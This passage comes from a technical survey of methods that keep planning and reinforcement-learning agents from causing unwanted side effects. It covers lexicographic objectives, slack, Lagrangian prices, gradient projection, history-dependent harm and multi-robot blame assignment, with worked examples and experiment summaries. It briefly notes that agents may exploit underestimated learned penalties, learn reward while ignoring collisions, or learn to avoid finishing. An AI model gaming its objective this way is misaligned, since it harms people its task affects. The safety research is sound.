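| Very many states, few of them relevant | Heuristic search with bounds from the first problem | Little benefit if the search has to generate most of the model |
| Deterministic policy with a guaranteed limit on task loss from every state | Lexicographic value iteration with $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ | It may leave nearly all of the slack unused |
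| Deterministic policy from one start | Comparison of the corners of the trade-off curve | It may miss the best deterministic policy |
| Several side effects with separate limits | Linear program with one constraint for each limit | The limits may conflict |
| State only partly observed | Lexicographic solvers for partially observable MDPs | Planning is much harder |

When the limits form a more complicated network than a chain or a fan, the designer can use a general graph of objectives. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) requires this graph to have no loops and to end in a single objective. If it ended in two, such as dirt and noise with neither ranked above the other, each would have its own optimal policy and nothing would determine which one the robot should follow.

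A robot with unreliable sensors may not know whether it is on the rug. Its policy then has to depend on its belief, a probability for each possible state. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein adapted slack to this setting and proposed two solvers. One extends lexicographic value iteration, and the other computes values only at selected beliefs.

An owner who wants a deterministic policy can still start from the linear program. A solution that randomises in one state is a mixture of two deterministic policies, and the one with the lower task cost is always within the slack. With a slack of 4 in the route example, that policy takes B, although C is the best deterministic choice. The robot could also take B and D on alternate days, which keeps the mixture's lower average penalty without randomising if the robot makes the same number of runs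 each day.

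## Learning a policy when the model is unknown

The linear program requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, an agent can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, observes the resulting costs, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to lower total costs. It should practise in a simulator if possible, because it will break some vases before it learns to avoid them.

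### A price on the constraint

Standard reinforcement learning minimises a single total. The Lagrangian method makes a constrained problem fit this form by putting a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on exceeding the limit. With a slack $\delta$, the agent minimises

$$C_1^{\pi} + \lambda\left(C_0^{\pi} - \tilde{C}_0^{*} - \delta\right),$$

where $\tilde{C}_0^{*}$ is an estimate of the lowest possible task cost. After each round of learning, the training program measures the policy's task cost and updates the price:

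$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \kappa\left(C_0^{\pi} - \tilde{C}_0^{*} - \delta\right)\right).$$

The price rises while the task loss exceeds the slack and falls otherwise, at a speed set by the step size $\kappa$. With a side-effect budget $b$, the agent minimises $C_0^{\pi} + \lambda\,(C_1^{\pi} - b)$, and the price follows the damage instead:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \kappa\left(C_1^{\pi} - b\right)\right).$$

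For any fixed Lagrange multiplier, the agent minimises a weighted sum, so the method amounts to an automatic search for the weight. *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy* (Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2026) formulates the budget version for any number of constraints, each with its own multiplier.

In the earlier example with four routes, a slack of 3 and a correct estimate of 10 steps give a limit of 13 steps. Suppose that the step size is 0.4 and that in each round the robot finds the best single route for the current Lagrange multiplier.

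| Round | Price | Route | Steps above the limit | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | D | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | D | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | B | −1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | B | −1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | B | −1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | D | 3 | 2.4 |

From round 3 the pattern repeats, with three rounds of B for each round of D. The average over a cycle is 13 steps and a penalty of 3.75, which is exactly the linear program's solution, but no single round produces that policy. The owner gets B if training stops after round 5, which leaves a third of the slack unused, or D if it stops after round 6, which loses 6 steps, twice the slack. A smaller step size keeps the Lagrange multiplier closer to 1.25, where B and D tie, but the robot still alternates between them. One remedy is to save the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random for each run.

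A budget of 2.5 causes the same problem. With a step size of 0.1, the Lagrange multiplier goes from 0 to 0.75 and then alternates between 1.0 and 0.75, while the robot alternates between D and B. A budget of 5 avoids the problem. The multiplier reaches 0.5 after one update and stays there because B meets the budget exactly.

Neural networks make the oscillation worse because they change gradually. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the policy is still adapting, so it overshoots and takes a long time to come down. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe Lagrangian methods as prone to oscillation and very sensitive to their settings. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, lists weak constraint satisfaction and oscillation as common faults. Al Ozaibi and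 colleagues adjust the multiplier with a PID controller, as Stooke and co-authors proposed in 2020. The simple update responds only to the accumulated excess, while a PID controller also responds to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. This reduces overshoot, but a deterministic robot still can't average B and D.

Another weakness of the slack version is that the agent has to estimate the optimal task cost. If training on the task alone finds B but misses A, the estimate is 12 steps and the limit 15, so the robot may take 5 extra steps when the owner permitted 3. An estimate that is too low does more damage. If it is 6 steps, the limit is 9, which no route meets. The Lagrange multiplier soon passes 2.5, the robot settles on A and dirties the rug on every run, and the multiplier keeps rising by 0.4 per round. If someone corrects the estimate once the multiplier has reached 40,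 the robot still crosses the rug for about 30 more rounds while the multiplier falls.

A designer can avoid the worse error, a limit that no policy can meet, by training several agents on the task alone and using the lowest cost any of them achieved in testing as the estimate of the optimum. Apart from sampling error, that cost can't be lower than the optimum, so at least one policy meets the limit. A side-effect budget doesn't need this estimate, but its Lagrange multiplier also grows without bound if no policy can meet the budget.

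### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

In 2022, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, presented two families of algorithms that learn strict orderings. The value-based family keeps a table of estimates $Q_i(s,a)$ for each objective. In terms of costs, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, incurs costs $c_0$ and $c_1$ and arrives in $s'$ makes two updates:

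$$Q_0(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_0(s,a) + \alpha\left[c_0 + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_0(s',a')\right],$$

$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_1(s,a) + \alpha\left[c_1 + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_1(s')} Q_1(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and $A_1(s')$ contains the actions whose estimated task cost is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. The agent usually takes the least damaging action in $A_1(s)$, and occasionally a random one to explore. The algorithm is lexicographic value iteration, except that it uses experience instead of known probabilities.

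Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if several conditions hold. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. Either every objective must be discounted or every policy must be certain to reach a terminal state. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. Finally, the tolerance must be positive but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions that are not tied. They acknowledge that this last condition is strong, because a designer generally can't work out in advance how small the tolerance must be.

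With a larger tolerance $\tau$, the eventual loss on the top objective is provably at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. This bound comes from the same geometric series as in lexicographic value iteration. A designer can therefore enforce a slack $\delta$ without a model by setting $\tau = (1-\gamma)\delta$, and the result is just as cautious as with lexicographic value iteration.

Policy-based methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, so they also work for continuous actions such as steering angles. They are Lagrangian methods that update the Lagrange multiplier using the task-loss form above, with a small tolerance in place of the slack. Learning the task first and addressing side effects afterwards can be slow, so Skalse and colleagues run all the updates at once, at different speeds. The policy adapts fastest to the task, the multiplier changes more slowly, and the policy adapts most slowly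 to side effects. Each slower update therefore works as if the faster ones had already settled.

Each algorithm in this family has the same guarantee as the single-objective algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm finds only local optima, so does the lexicographic version. The tolerance shrinks to zero during training, so the theorem covers strict orderings but not a fixed slack. A designer can hold the tolerance at $\delta$, but then has to test the result experimentally.

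Skalse and colleagues argue that an ordering suits a designer who wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe a policy can be. A budget set without that knowledge may be needlessly loose or impossible to meet. An agent that ranks side effects first takes D when it is open and C when it isn't, and nobody has to choose a number. The argument also works when the task ranks first, since nobody needs to know beforehand how quickly the robot can do the job. But the agent must learn the top objective well enough to recognise its optimum, and a poor estimate of that objective affects everything ranked below it.

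In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues ranked avoiding a safety cost first and the task second, the reverse of the order for tolerable side effects. They compared their algorithms with three constrained reinforcement learning methods, RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC, and ran each ten times per environment.

- In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All the methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour. Among the safe ones, the value-based algorithm earned the most reward, roughly as much as agents that ignored the cost.
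- In GridNav, an agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of moving it in a random direction. The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based ones were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned more.
- In a traffic simulation, a car crosses a busy intersection, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. Every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet all of them learned to collect more reward.

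Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, because the agent improves the lower-priority objective when the top-priority one is too hard to learn. This is reasonable if the top priority is keeping a rug clean. In the traffic simulation, however, the car learned to reach its destination but not to avoid collisions. The algorithms' safety guarantees also cover only the final policy, not the agent's behavior during training.

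### Thresholds fail when the path matters

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ), which dates back to 1998 work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, gives every objective except the last a fixed threshold, like the deadline in steps described earlier. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu show that TLQ fails on a common type of problem, where the primary objective rewards the agent only for reaching a goal state and the secondary objective depends on the path but gives the agent no reason to finish. Side-effect problems often have this form. For example, when a robot has to deliver the box, the penalty depends on its route but is zero if it stands still.

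The problem appears in their maze, where the goal is two cells above the start, with a bad tile in between. The direct path takes two moves and crosses the bad tile, while the clean path takes four: right, up, up and left. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Let the discount factor be 0.95.

In the original TLQ, the agent caps every value at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the final move into the goal has a value of 0.8. The move before it has at most $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$, and earlier moves have less. No other move reaches the threshold, so the agent keeps maximising the primary objective and crosses the bad tile. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it lowers all these values in proportion. Without discounting, every action has a value of 0.8, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

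A later version by Li and Czarnecki uses a slack in each state instead. The slack then has to meet two requirements:

- At the start, going right leads to the goal more slowly than going up, and their values are $\gamma^3$ and $\gamma$. The slack must be at least $0.95 - 0.857 = 0.093$ to allow the detour.
- Beside the goal, moving left has a value of 1 and bumping into the wall has a value of $\gamma$. The slack must be below $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$ to rule out bumping into the wall for ever.

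No slack meets both requirements unless $\gamma + \gamma^2 < 1$, which requires a discount factor below about 0.62. An agent with such a low factor would give almost no weight to a goal ten steps away. Penalizing each step by one unit instead of rewarding arrival doesn't solve the problem either. The detour then loses two steps in a single choice, while each wait loses only one, so any slack that permits the detour also permits waiting. A slack of two steps for the whole run, as in the linear program, permits the detour but doesn't let the agent wait forever.

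In a longer maze, four barriers lie across the direct path, and each takes two extra steps to avoid. The first and last have a penalty of 5, and the middle two have a penalty of 4. Avoiding only the two worst barriers is a sensible compromise and the best use of a slack of four steps for the whole run. TLQ can't learn this policy with any uniform threshold or slack. If the slack applies in each state, a slack large enough to permit the detour around the last barrier also permits the detours around the earlier ones, because discounting makes the same delay reduce the value less when the goal is further away.

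Vamplew and co-authors showed in 2011 that TLQ fails when the thresholded objective accumulates along the path. The problem arises if the designer measures the task by elapsed time, because Q-values cover only future time and the agent ignores the time it has already used.

Tercan and Prabhu tried several repairs. In one, the agent updates its task values by assuming that its next action will be the one it would actually choose after considering the lower objective. In the maze, this makes the values cycle. Bumping into the wall looks acceptable while the agent plans to go left afterwards. Once the agent starts to prefer bumping into the wall, the value of that action falls below the threshold, so the agent goes left again and the value recovers.

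Another fix adds to the state how much of its limit the agent has used. For the box-pushing robot, the state would include the number of steps left before its deadline. An ordinary learning algorithm can then handle the problem, with a large extra penalty for finishing late. The deadline applies to each run and not only to the average, but the agent has many more states to learn about. Tercan and Prabhu warn that, until the agent learns to stay within its limit, it is penalized every time it finishes and may learn to avoid finishing.

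### Projecting one gradient onto another

Tercan and Prabhu's main proposal drops value tables in favour of policy gradients. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest. If the gradients of the task and the side-effect objective conflict, following the second one harms the task. Their method bends it until it no longer does:

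1. Find the highest-ranked objective that hasn't reached its threshold, or take the last one if all the others have.
2. Compute its gradient. For each higher objective in turn, project the gradient onto a cone around that objective's own gradient.
3. If the result lies inside all the cones, take a small step in that direction. Otherwise stop.

The cone around a gradient $a$ contains every direction within an angle of $90^\circ - \Delta$ of $a$. With $\Delta = 0$, the cone is a half-space of all directions that don't immediately harm the higher objective. But real steps have finite size, and a step at exactly $90^\circ$ to the gradient lowers a strictly concave objective, so a positive $\Delta$ adds a safety margin.

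Suppose a policy has two parameters, the task gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the side-effect gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Following the side-effect gradient would harm the task. Its half-space projection is $(0, 1)$, which leaves the task unchanged to a first approximation. With $\Delta = 10^\circ$ the projection is about $(0.14, 0.80)$, which reduces side effects less but also improves the task a little.

An agent this cautious can't use a slack, because it never lets the task get worse. Tercan and Prabhu therefore add an option to ignore any objective that is currently better than its threshold. If the threshold is set at the optimal task cost plus the slack, the agent can let the task cost rise to that threshold. They prove that the method without this option improves steadily, but only for small steps and concave objectives, and the performance of a neural-network policy is rarely a concave function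 of its parameters.

Tercan and Prabhu trained a small neural network with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. They counted a training run as successful if its final policy met the objectives in at least 90 per cent of 100 test episodes. When avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 runs succeeded. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad tiles second, which is the ordering that matters for side effects, 4 of 10 succeeded after 4,000 episodes each. The method can therefore solve a problem on which TLQ fails, but with this ordering it failed in most runs, even in a small maze. Tercan and Prabhu expect more stable policy-gradient algorithms to do better.

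Another test of the method used a binary tree with six objectives, where the agent has to find the leaf that matches a user's preferences. TLQ and the half-space projection both failed. The cone projection succeeded with a suitable $\Delta$, but the results were sensitive to its value.

### Prioritised and constrained learning in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *LPPG-RL*, returned to half-spaces and looked for the cause of failure elsewhere. Given the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$ in order of priority, their method takes the direction closest to the lowest-ranked gradient that doesn't harm any higher objective:

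$$\min_{d} \; \lVert d - g_M \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^{\top} d \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } i .$$

An agent can get stuck if no such direction exists, or if it spends its early training pursuing the lowest objective and rarely visits the states that matter for the higher ones. The method therefore picks a random number $N$ before each update and considers only the top $N$ objectives. If it finds no usable direction, it drops the lowest one and tries again.

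The tests took place on a simulated 2D plane with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent's priorities, in order, were to stay within the boundary, avoid the obstacle, and reach the goal. The table gives average returns over ten training runs of a million steps each. A return of zero means no collisions with the obstacle.

| Method | Boundary | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection (Tercan and Prabhu) | 100 | −19 | 714 |
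| Policy-based lexicographic learning (Skalse and colleagues) | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG without the random choice of objectives | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

The first three methods achieved a higher goal return by driving through an obstacle, although avoiding it was supposed to take priority over reaching the goal. Only the full method followed that order, and its goal return was about 40 per cent lower. With two goals, again only the full method completed every objective, whichever goal came first. Qiu and colleagues attribute the older methods' failures to thresholds and penalty settings that are hard to choose without prior knowledge. They chose those settings themselves, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

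Their version computes each direction in 0.9 milliseconds for the one-goal problem, compared with 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers. This speed advantage disappears at about a hundred goals. The method also allows a small decline in a higher objective at each update. These declines can add up over thousands of updates, so the allowance doesn't limit the total loss as a slack does. To enforce a slack, a designer can measure the task loss from a fixed estimate of the optimum and restore the task constraint when the loss reaches $\delta$.

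Hazra and colleagues avoid the moving price by using a fixed weight and a curved penalty on the excess $x = C_1^{\pi} - b$. Above the budget, the penalty is simply $x$. Below it, the agent receives a growing bonus that levels off at $\alpha$:

$$p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\left(e^{x/\alpha} - 1\right) & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

The agent therefore has a reason to stay clear of the limit before crossing it, and the slope doesn't jump at the limit. Hazra and colleagues' guarantee requires a weight at least as large as the constraint's shadow price, which is 0.8 steps per unit for a budget of 2.5 in the four-route example. A larger weight makes the agent more careful than necessary. With a weight of 2 and $\alpha = 1$, the best mixture of B and D has a penalty of about 1.6 and takes 14.7 steps, while a mixture that used the full budget would take only 14. They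 compared the method with eight others, including two Lagrangian ones, on simulated robots with speed limits, and report that it balanced reward and safety better.

Al Ozaibi and colleagues let the weights vary by state. Every five steps, a high-level policy sets the weights on reaching the goal, making progress, saving energy and avoiding collisions, and a low-level policy acts on them. A Lagrangian penalty on collisions discourages dangerous choices. In a preliminary test with a simulated point moving among obstacles, the high-level policy kept a wide range of weightings in open space and narrowed it near obstacles. They also warn that changing the weights during a run may lead the agent to states it rarely visited under the old weights, where earlier evidence that it met the constraint no longer applies.

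These 2025 and 2026 experiments used standard safety costs, namely collisions, forbidden areas and speed limits. The closest test to a side-effect problem is still the maze in which the agent's first priority is reaching the goal and its second is avoiding bad tiles. In all of these tests, the agent observed the true cost of each action. A robot that has learned its penalty from feedback may find actions whose damage the penalty underestimates, and reinforcement learning will favour those actions because their learned penalty is too low. Before relying on a learned policy, a designer can build a small version of the environment with known transition probabilities, solve it with the linear program, and check whether the learning algorithm reaches the same task cost and penalty.

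## Handling effects of histories, of several agents, and effects that cannot be avoided

A linear program and a learning algorithm can produce the same wrong policy because both rely on the same penalty. The methods so far assign a penalty $R_N(s,a)$ to one action of one agent in one state. Such a penalty cannot capture that an owner accepts occasional but not frequent splashing, or that noise arises only when two robots push boxes at once. Even a correct penalty cannot keep the rug clean if every route crosses it.

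### Harm that depends on the whole run

Suppose a car's route has three puddles. Driving through a puddle takes 2 units of time at low speed and 1 at high speed. The owner doesn't mind two splashes per trip but objects to three, so the car should slow down once. With a penalty of zero per splash, it never slows down. With any positive penalty and plenty of slack, it slows down three times and wastes two units of time. A slack of exactly 1 gives the right behaviour, but only by coincidence, since the same slack leaves four splashes on a road with five puddles.

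The first sign that a side effect depends on history is inconsistent feedback. For example, the owner approves driving fast through a puddle early in one trip but rejects it late in another. A missing feature causes the same inconsistency, but the designer can tell the two causes apart by grouping the conflicting records by what the car had done earlier in the trip. If the rejections begin after the second splash, the history matters, but if they are unrelated to earlier events, the state probably lacks a feature, such as a pedestrian beside the puddle. Another sign that history matters is that the owner approves each action on its own but objects to the whole trip.

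A designer who knows the owner's rule can add a counter to the state. Counting splashes up to three multiplies the number of states by four. Other rules need more memory, such as a rule that harm occurs when the car spends over 25 per cent of its route driving fast through puddles. To apply this rule exactly on routes of up to 40 steps, the car could track four times the number of steps spent driving fast through puddles, minus the total number of steps, which can take up to 161 values. Often nobody can state the rule, but people can still say whether a particular trip was acceptable.

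Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, learn the rule from such judgements. They sort complete trajectories into categories, in their experiments no harm, mild harm and severe harm. Each trajectory belongs to one category, generally that of the worst effect in it. In terms of costs, the planner then solves

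$$\min_{\pi} \; C_0^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_0^{\pi} \le C_0^{*} + \delta, \qquad F_c^{\pi} \le \alpha_c \;\text{ for each category } c,$$

$$\text{where} \quad F_c^{\pi} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \Pr(\text{a run ends in category } c \text{ at step } t+1).$$

The user sets the slack $\delta$ and the frequency limits $\alpha_c$. Because the planner minimises the task cost, the slack never changes which of the permitted policies it chooses. The slack's only effect is to leave the problem without a solution when meeting the frequency limits would take too long. The method therefore limits how often side effects occur and caps the delay allowed for meeting those limits.

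Discounting also distorts the limits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 100-step run counted as harmful at its last step adds only $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37, to the frequency, so a limit of 0.1 would permit harm on about 27 per cent of such runs. A limit of zero avoids this problem.

### Learning and using the controller

A finite state controller supplies the missing memory. It has a few nodes and rules for moving between them, and it processes a run one step at a time.

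1. A labelling function $L$ turns each step $(s,a,s')$ into an observation $\sigma$, a short list of true-or-false facts. In the driving example, the facts are whether the car is in a puddle near pedestrians, whether it is in a puddle without pedestrians, whether its speed is high, and whether it has reached the goal.
2. The controller moves from node $u$ to node $u'$ with probability $D(u' \mid u,\sigma)$.
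3. When the run ends, the controller enters a terminal node $u_\bot$ and outputs category $c$ with probability $W(c \mid u,\sigma)$, where $u$ is the node it has just left.

The nodes have no meaning before training, but afterwards one of them might correspond to "one splash so far". The designer has to supply the labelling function, which can use only features in the state. A controller can therefore keep track of earlier puddles, but it can't detect a puddle that the state leaves out.

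The training data contain the observations and the final category of each run, but not the nodes in between. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current probabilities to estimate how often the controller made each move and produced each category. The second step replaces each probability with the corresponding share of these estimated counts. For example, if the controller received the observation of a fast drive through a puddle an estimated 10 times while in node 1, and moved to node 2 on 8 of them, the new probability of that move is 0.8. Each round makes the training data at least as probable as before. The result can still be a poor local optimum, so it makes sense to train from several starting points.

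The planner combines the controller with the task model. The probability of moving from the pair $(u,s)$ to the pair $(u',s')$ is

$$P(u',s' \mid u,s,a) = T(s,a,s')\, D\big(u' \mid u, L(s,a,s')\big).$$

With expected discounted counts $x(u,s,a)$, the frequency of category $c$ is

$$F_c = \sum_{u,s,a} x(u,s,a) \sum_{s'} P(u_\bot, s' \mid u,s,a)\, W\big(c \mid u, L(s,a,s')\big).$$

This expression is linear in $x$, so the limits can be added to the linear program for a known model. With an eight-node controller, the program has up to eight times as many variables, but the policy can depend on the node, so the car can drive fast through the first two puddles and slow down for the third.

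### What the controller experiments show

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on two 15-by-15 grids. In the box-pushing task, harm is mild if a run dirties 1 to 25 per cent of the rug and severe above that. The robot can also wrap the box in a protective sheet at a cost of 5. In the driving task, the 25 per cent rule above defines mild harm, and driving fast through a puddle near pedestrians is severe.

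| Domain | Training runs | Test runs | Accuracy with 4 nodes | Controller chosen | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | 75 | 305 | 67% | 8 nodes | 91% |
| Driving | 300 | 1,155 | 67% | 7 nodes | 89% |

They then set the limits for mild and severe harm to zero and simulated each policy 10,000 times. In driving, the new method caused no harm with slacks of 15, 20 and 25 per cent. In box-pushing, it found no permitted policy at 15 per cent and caused no harm at 20 or 25. The earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which uses lexicographic value iteration, did badly even with a perfect model of which actions cause side effects. With slacks of 20 and 25 per cent, it caused severe harm in about 95 per cent of box-pushing runs and 99 per cent of driving runs.

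Most of this gap may be unrelated to memory. The earlier method also failed when each harmful action counted separately, with side effects on 97 per cent of box-pushing runs and every driving run at a slack of 25 per cent. It failed because it converts the overall slack into a much smaller local one. In a small test, the robot had a slack of 5, exactly enough to wrap the box, but the method reduced this to a local slack of $(1-0.99)\times 5 = 0.05$, which ruled out wrapping. A linear program with an ordinary penalty and no controller would have been a fairer comparison.

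The limits of zero also made the box-pushing test easier. Under those limits, practically any dirt counts as harm, so a fixed penalty for each unwrapped push across the rug would lead to the same behaviour. The driving test is closer to the original problem because its rule allows some splashes. Srivastava and colleagues also tried other limits and again found no side effects, which is reassuring but doesn't show how well the planner uses an owner's tolerance for occasional harm.

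### Harm that agents cause together

With several agents, the missing information is what the other agents are doing. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that push boxes in adjacent rooms. One robot makes negligible noise, so each would pass a test on its own, but two neighbours disturb people when they push boxes across noisy floors at the same time.

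A designer can detect joint effects by running each robot alone and then running them all together. If the joint penalty exceeds the sum of the separate ones, the robots interact. Testing them in pairs helps locate the interaction, and seven robots make only 21 pairs. Pairwise tests miss harm that needs three robots, such as blocking a corridor that stays passable with two robots in it. Joint harm makes feedback look inconsistent, as effects that depend on history do, but the inconsistency disappears when the other robots stay parked.

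Choudhury and colleagues formulate the problem as a lexicographic decentralised MDP. In a decentralised MDP, several agents each choose their own actions. The robots' tasks are independent of one another, so the transition probabilities multiply and the task costs add up:

$$T(s,a,s') = \prod_{i=1}^{n} T_i(s_i,a_i,s'_i), \qquad c_0(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{0,i}(s_i,a_i).$$

Each robot can therefore plan its own task as an ordinary MDP. The penalty connects them. It is a sum over groups $l$ of robots that can do harm together:

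$$R_N(s,a) = \sum_{l} R_l(s_l,a_l).$$

Each robot has its own slack $\delta_i$, and the robots together minimise the joint penalty within these slacks. The designer supplies the groups, which keep the problem manageable if they are small. For example, six robots with five actions each have $5^6 = 15{,}625$ joint actions, but if the rooms form a row and only neighbours interact, five tables of 25 action pairs describe the penalty in a given state.

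The robots learn with a coordinated form of lexicographic Q-learning:

1. Each robot learns the value of its actions for its own task and discards those that exceed its local slack.
2. It sends the remaining actions to the other robots in its groups.
3. The robots exchange messages to find the joint action with the lowest expected total penalty. They use Max-Sum, an algorithm for dividing such a search among several agents.
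4. One robot in each group updates the group's table with the penalty that it observes.

Max-Sum is guaranteed to find the best joint action when the connections between robots form a tree, as they did in all the tests. The guarantee doesn't hold when the connections form loops, which is likely in an open warehouse.

Choudhury and colleagues compared this method with two that don't coordinate. In one, robots divide each group's penalty equally, and in the other, each robot has a separate penalty from an idealised model that would be hard to obtain in practice. Coordination left the fewest side effects in box-pushing problems with four to seven robots, and it removed 90 per cent of side effects with seven. The table gives the average percentage of slack that the robots used.

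| Robots | Coordinated | Equal shares | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 35.9 | 45.7 | 26.4 |

The best reduction therefore came with by far the largest loss on the task. The seven-robot problem also had larger rooms, so the number of robots may not be the reason. Equal shares of the penalty waste slack. Suppose one robot can avoid the noisy floor with one extra step and its neighbour needs six. Only one of them has to avoid it, but if both have a share of the penalty and enough slack, both take the detour and lose seven steps in total, when coordinated robots could lose only one.

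Averages also hide how unevenly the delay is spread across robots. With four robots and equal shares, one robot used 21.6 per cent of its slack and another 0.5 per cent. A separate slack for each robot limits this inequality but doesn't remove it.

The algorithm that computes the smallest slack for a single robot doesn't carry over directly to several robots. A robot whose only route crosses a noisy floor can't avoid that floor, but two such robots can avoid the noise if one waits for the other. Choudhury and colleagues therefore tried a range of slacks. In a second domain, where painting robots block corridors, side effects fell by about half once the robots had enough human feedback to learn the penalty.

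### Assigning blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider this kind of coordination too slow for large teams, so they divide the joint penalty among the robots once and let each robot plan alone. In their warehouse example, several robots carry large shelves through the same narrow corridor and block it for people.

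First, every robot plans its own task as if there were no side effects. A central monitor, which already has a model of the joint penalty, then evaluates what the robots would do together. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance, the monitor divides it according to how much each robot could have lowered it. For robot $i$ in joint state $s$, the monitor considers the reachable states $s'$ that differ only in features which that robot controls and which affect the harm, such as the size of its shelf. It calculates

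$$b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^{\max} + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big), \qquad B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\, R_N(s).$$

Here $R_N^{\max}$ is the largest possible joint penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The robot then uses the blame $B_i$ as its own side-effect penalty and plans again with lexicographic value iteration.

Suppose two robots share a corridor with a joint penalty of 10, and the largest possible penalty is 20. The first could have lowered the joint penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, while the second could not have lowered it. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $b_1 = 14$ and $b_2 = 10$, so their blame is 5.8 and 4.2. The second robot gets 42 per cent of the blame, although Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe blame as proportional to a robot's ability to reduce the harm. If the largest possible penalty were 200, the blame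 would be 5.1 and 4.9. Including this constant in the formula brings the shares closer together but keeps their order, which the monitor can use to decide which robots should plan again.

Assigning blame once covers only the situations that the original policies lead to, and the new policies may cause harm elsewhere. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model on the assigned penalties to predict the blame in other situations. Each robot's penalty still depends only on its own state, so a robot may learn to keep large shelves out of the corridor even when the corridor is otherwise empty.

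They tested the method in simulations of underwater robots near coral, cooks in a shared kitchen, and the warehouse. In teams of 25, replanning for only the robots most to blame reduced the harm considerably. Replanning for all of them sometimes still left some harm, because the robots had to do their tasks optimally. With 100 robots, the method with the trained model took about 6 minutes for the coral problems and 19 for the warehouse, but nearly five hours for the kitchen.

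A test with two real robots used a layout in which some side effects were unavoidable. The average rate of side-effect encounters was 40.3 per cent with the original policies and 10.3 per cent with blame assignment. Difference rewards, a standard method that credits each agent by comparing outcomes with and without its contribution, reduced the rate only to 38.9 per cent. A version of the caring coefficients of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised it to 46.8 per cent.

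Shapley values are a better-known way to divide blame. They average what an agent adds to every possible group of the others. With 25 agents, there are about 17 million such groups for each agent. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou et al., 2025) uses Shapley values to explain how one agent's action affects an outcome through the responses of other agents. This method could help a designer investigate harm after it occurs, but it doesn't compute a policy that avoids the harm.

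*Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) treats the conditions under which joint harm occurs as a context with its own priorities. It leaves open how to handle contexts that change over time or that agents can only partly observe. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives cooperating agents one shared cost and a fixed budget for each episode. A shared budget works well for limiting how often a warehouse's corridors are blocked, but separate slacks are better for limiting each robot's delay.

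### Changing the surroundings

If the smallest slack that avoids a side effect is infinite, no amount of extra time will prevent it. A designer who has only penalties learned from feedback may first notice that more slack and more feedback no longer reduce the damage. Missing features can produce the same plateau, so the designer should compare the predicted penalty with the observed one. If both are positive and roughly equal, the penalty model accounts for the damage, but the robot cannot avoid it. If the predicted penalty is well below the observed one, the penalty model is wrong.

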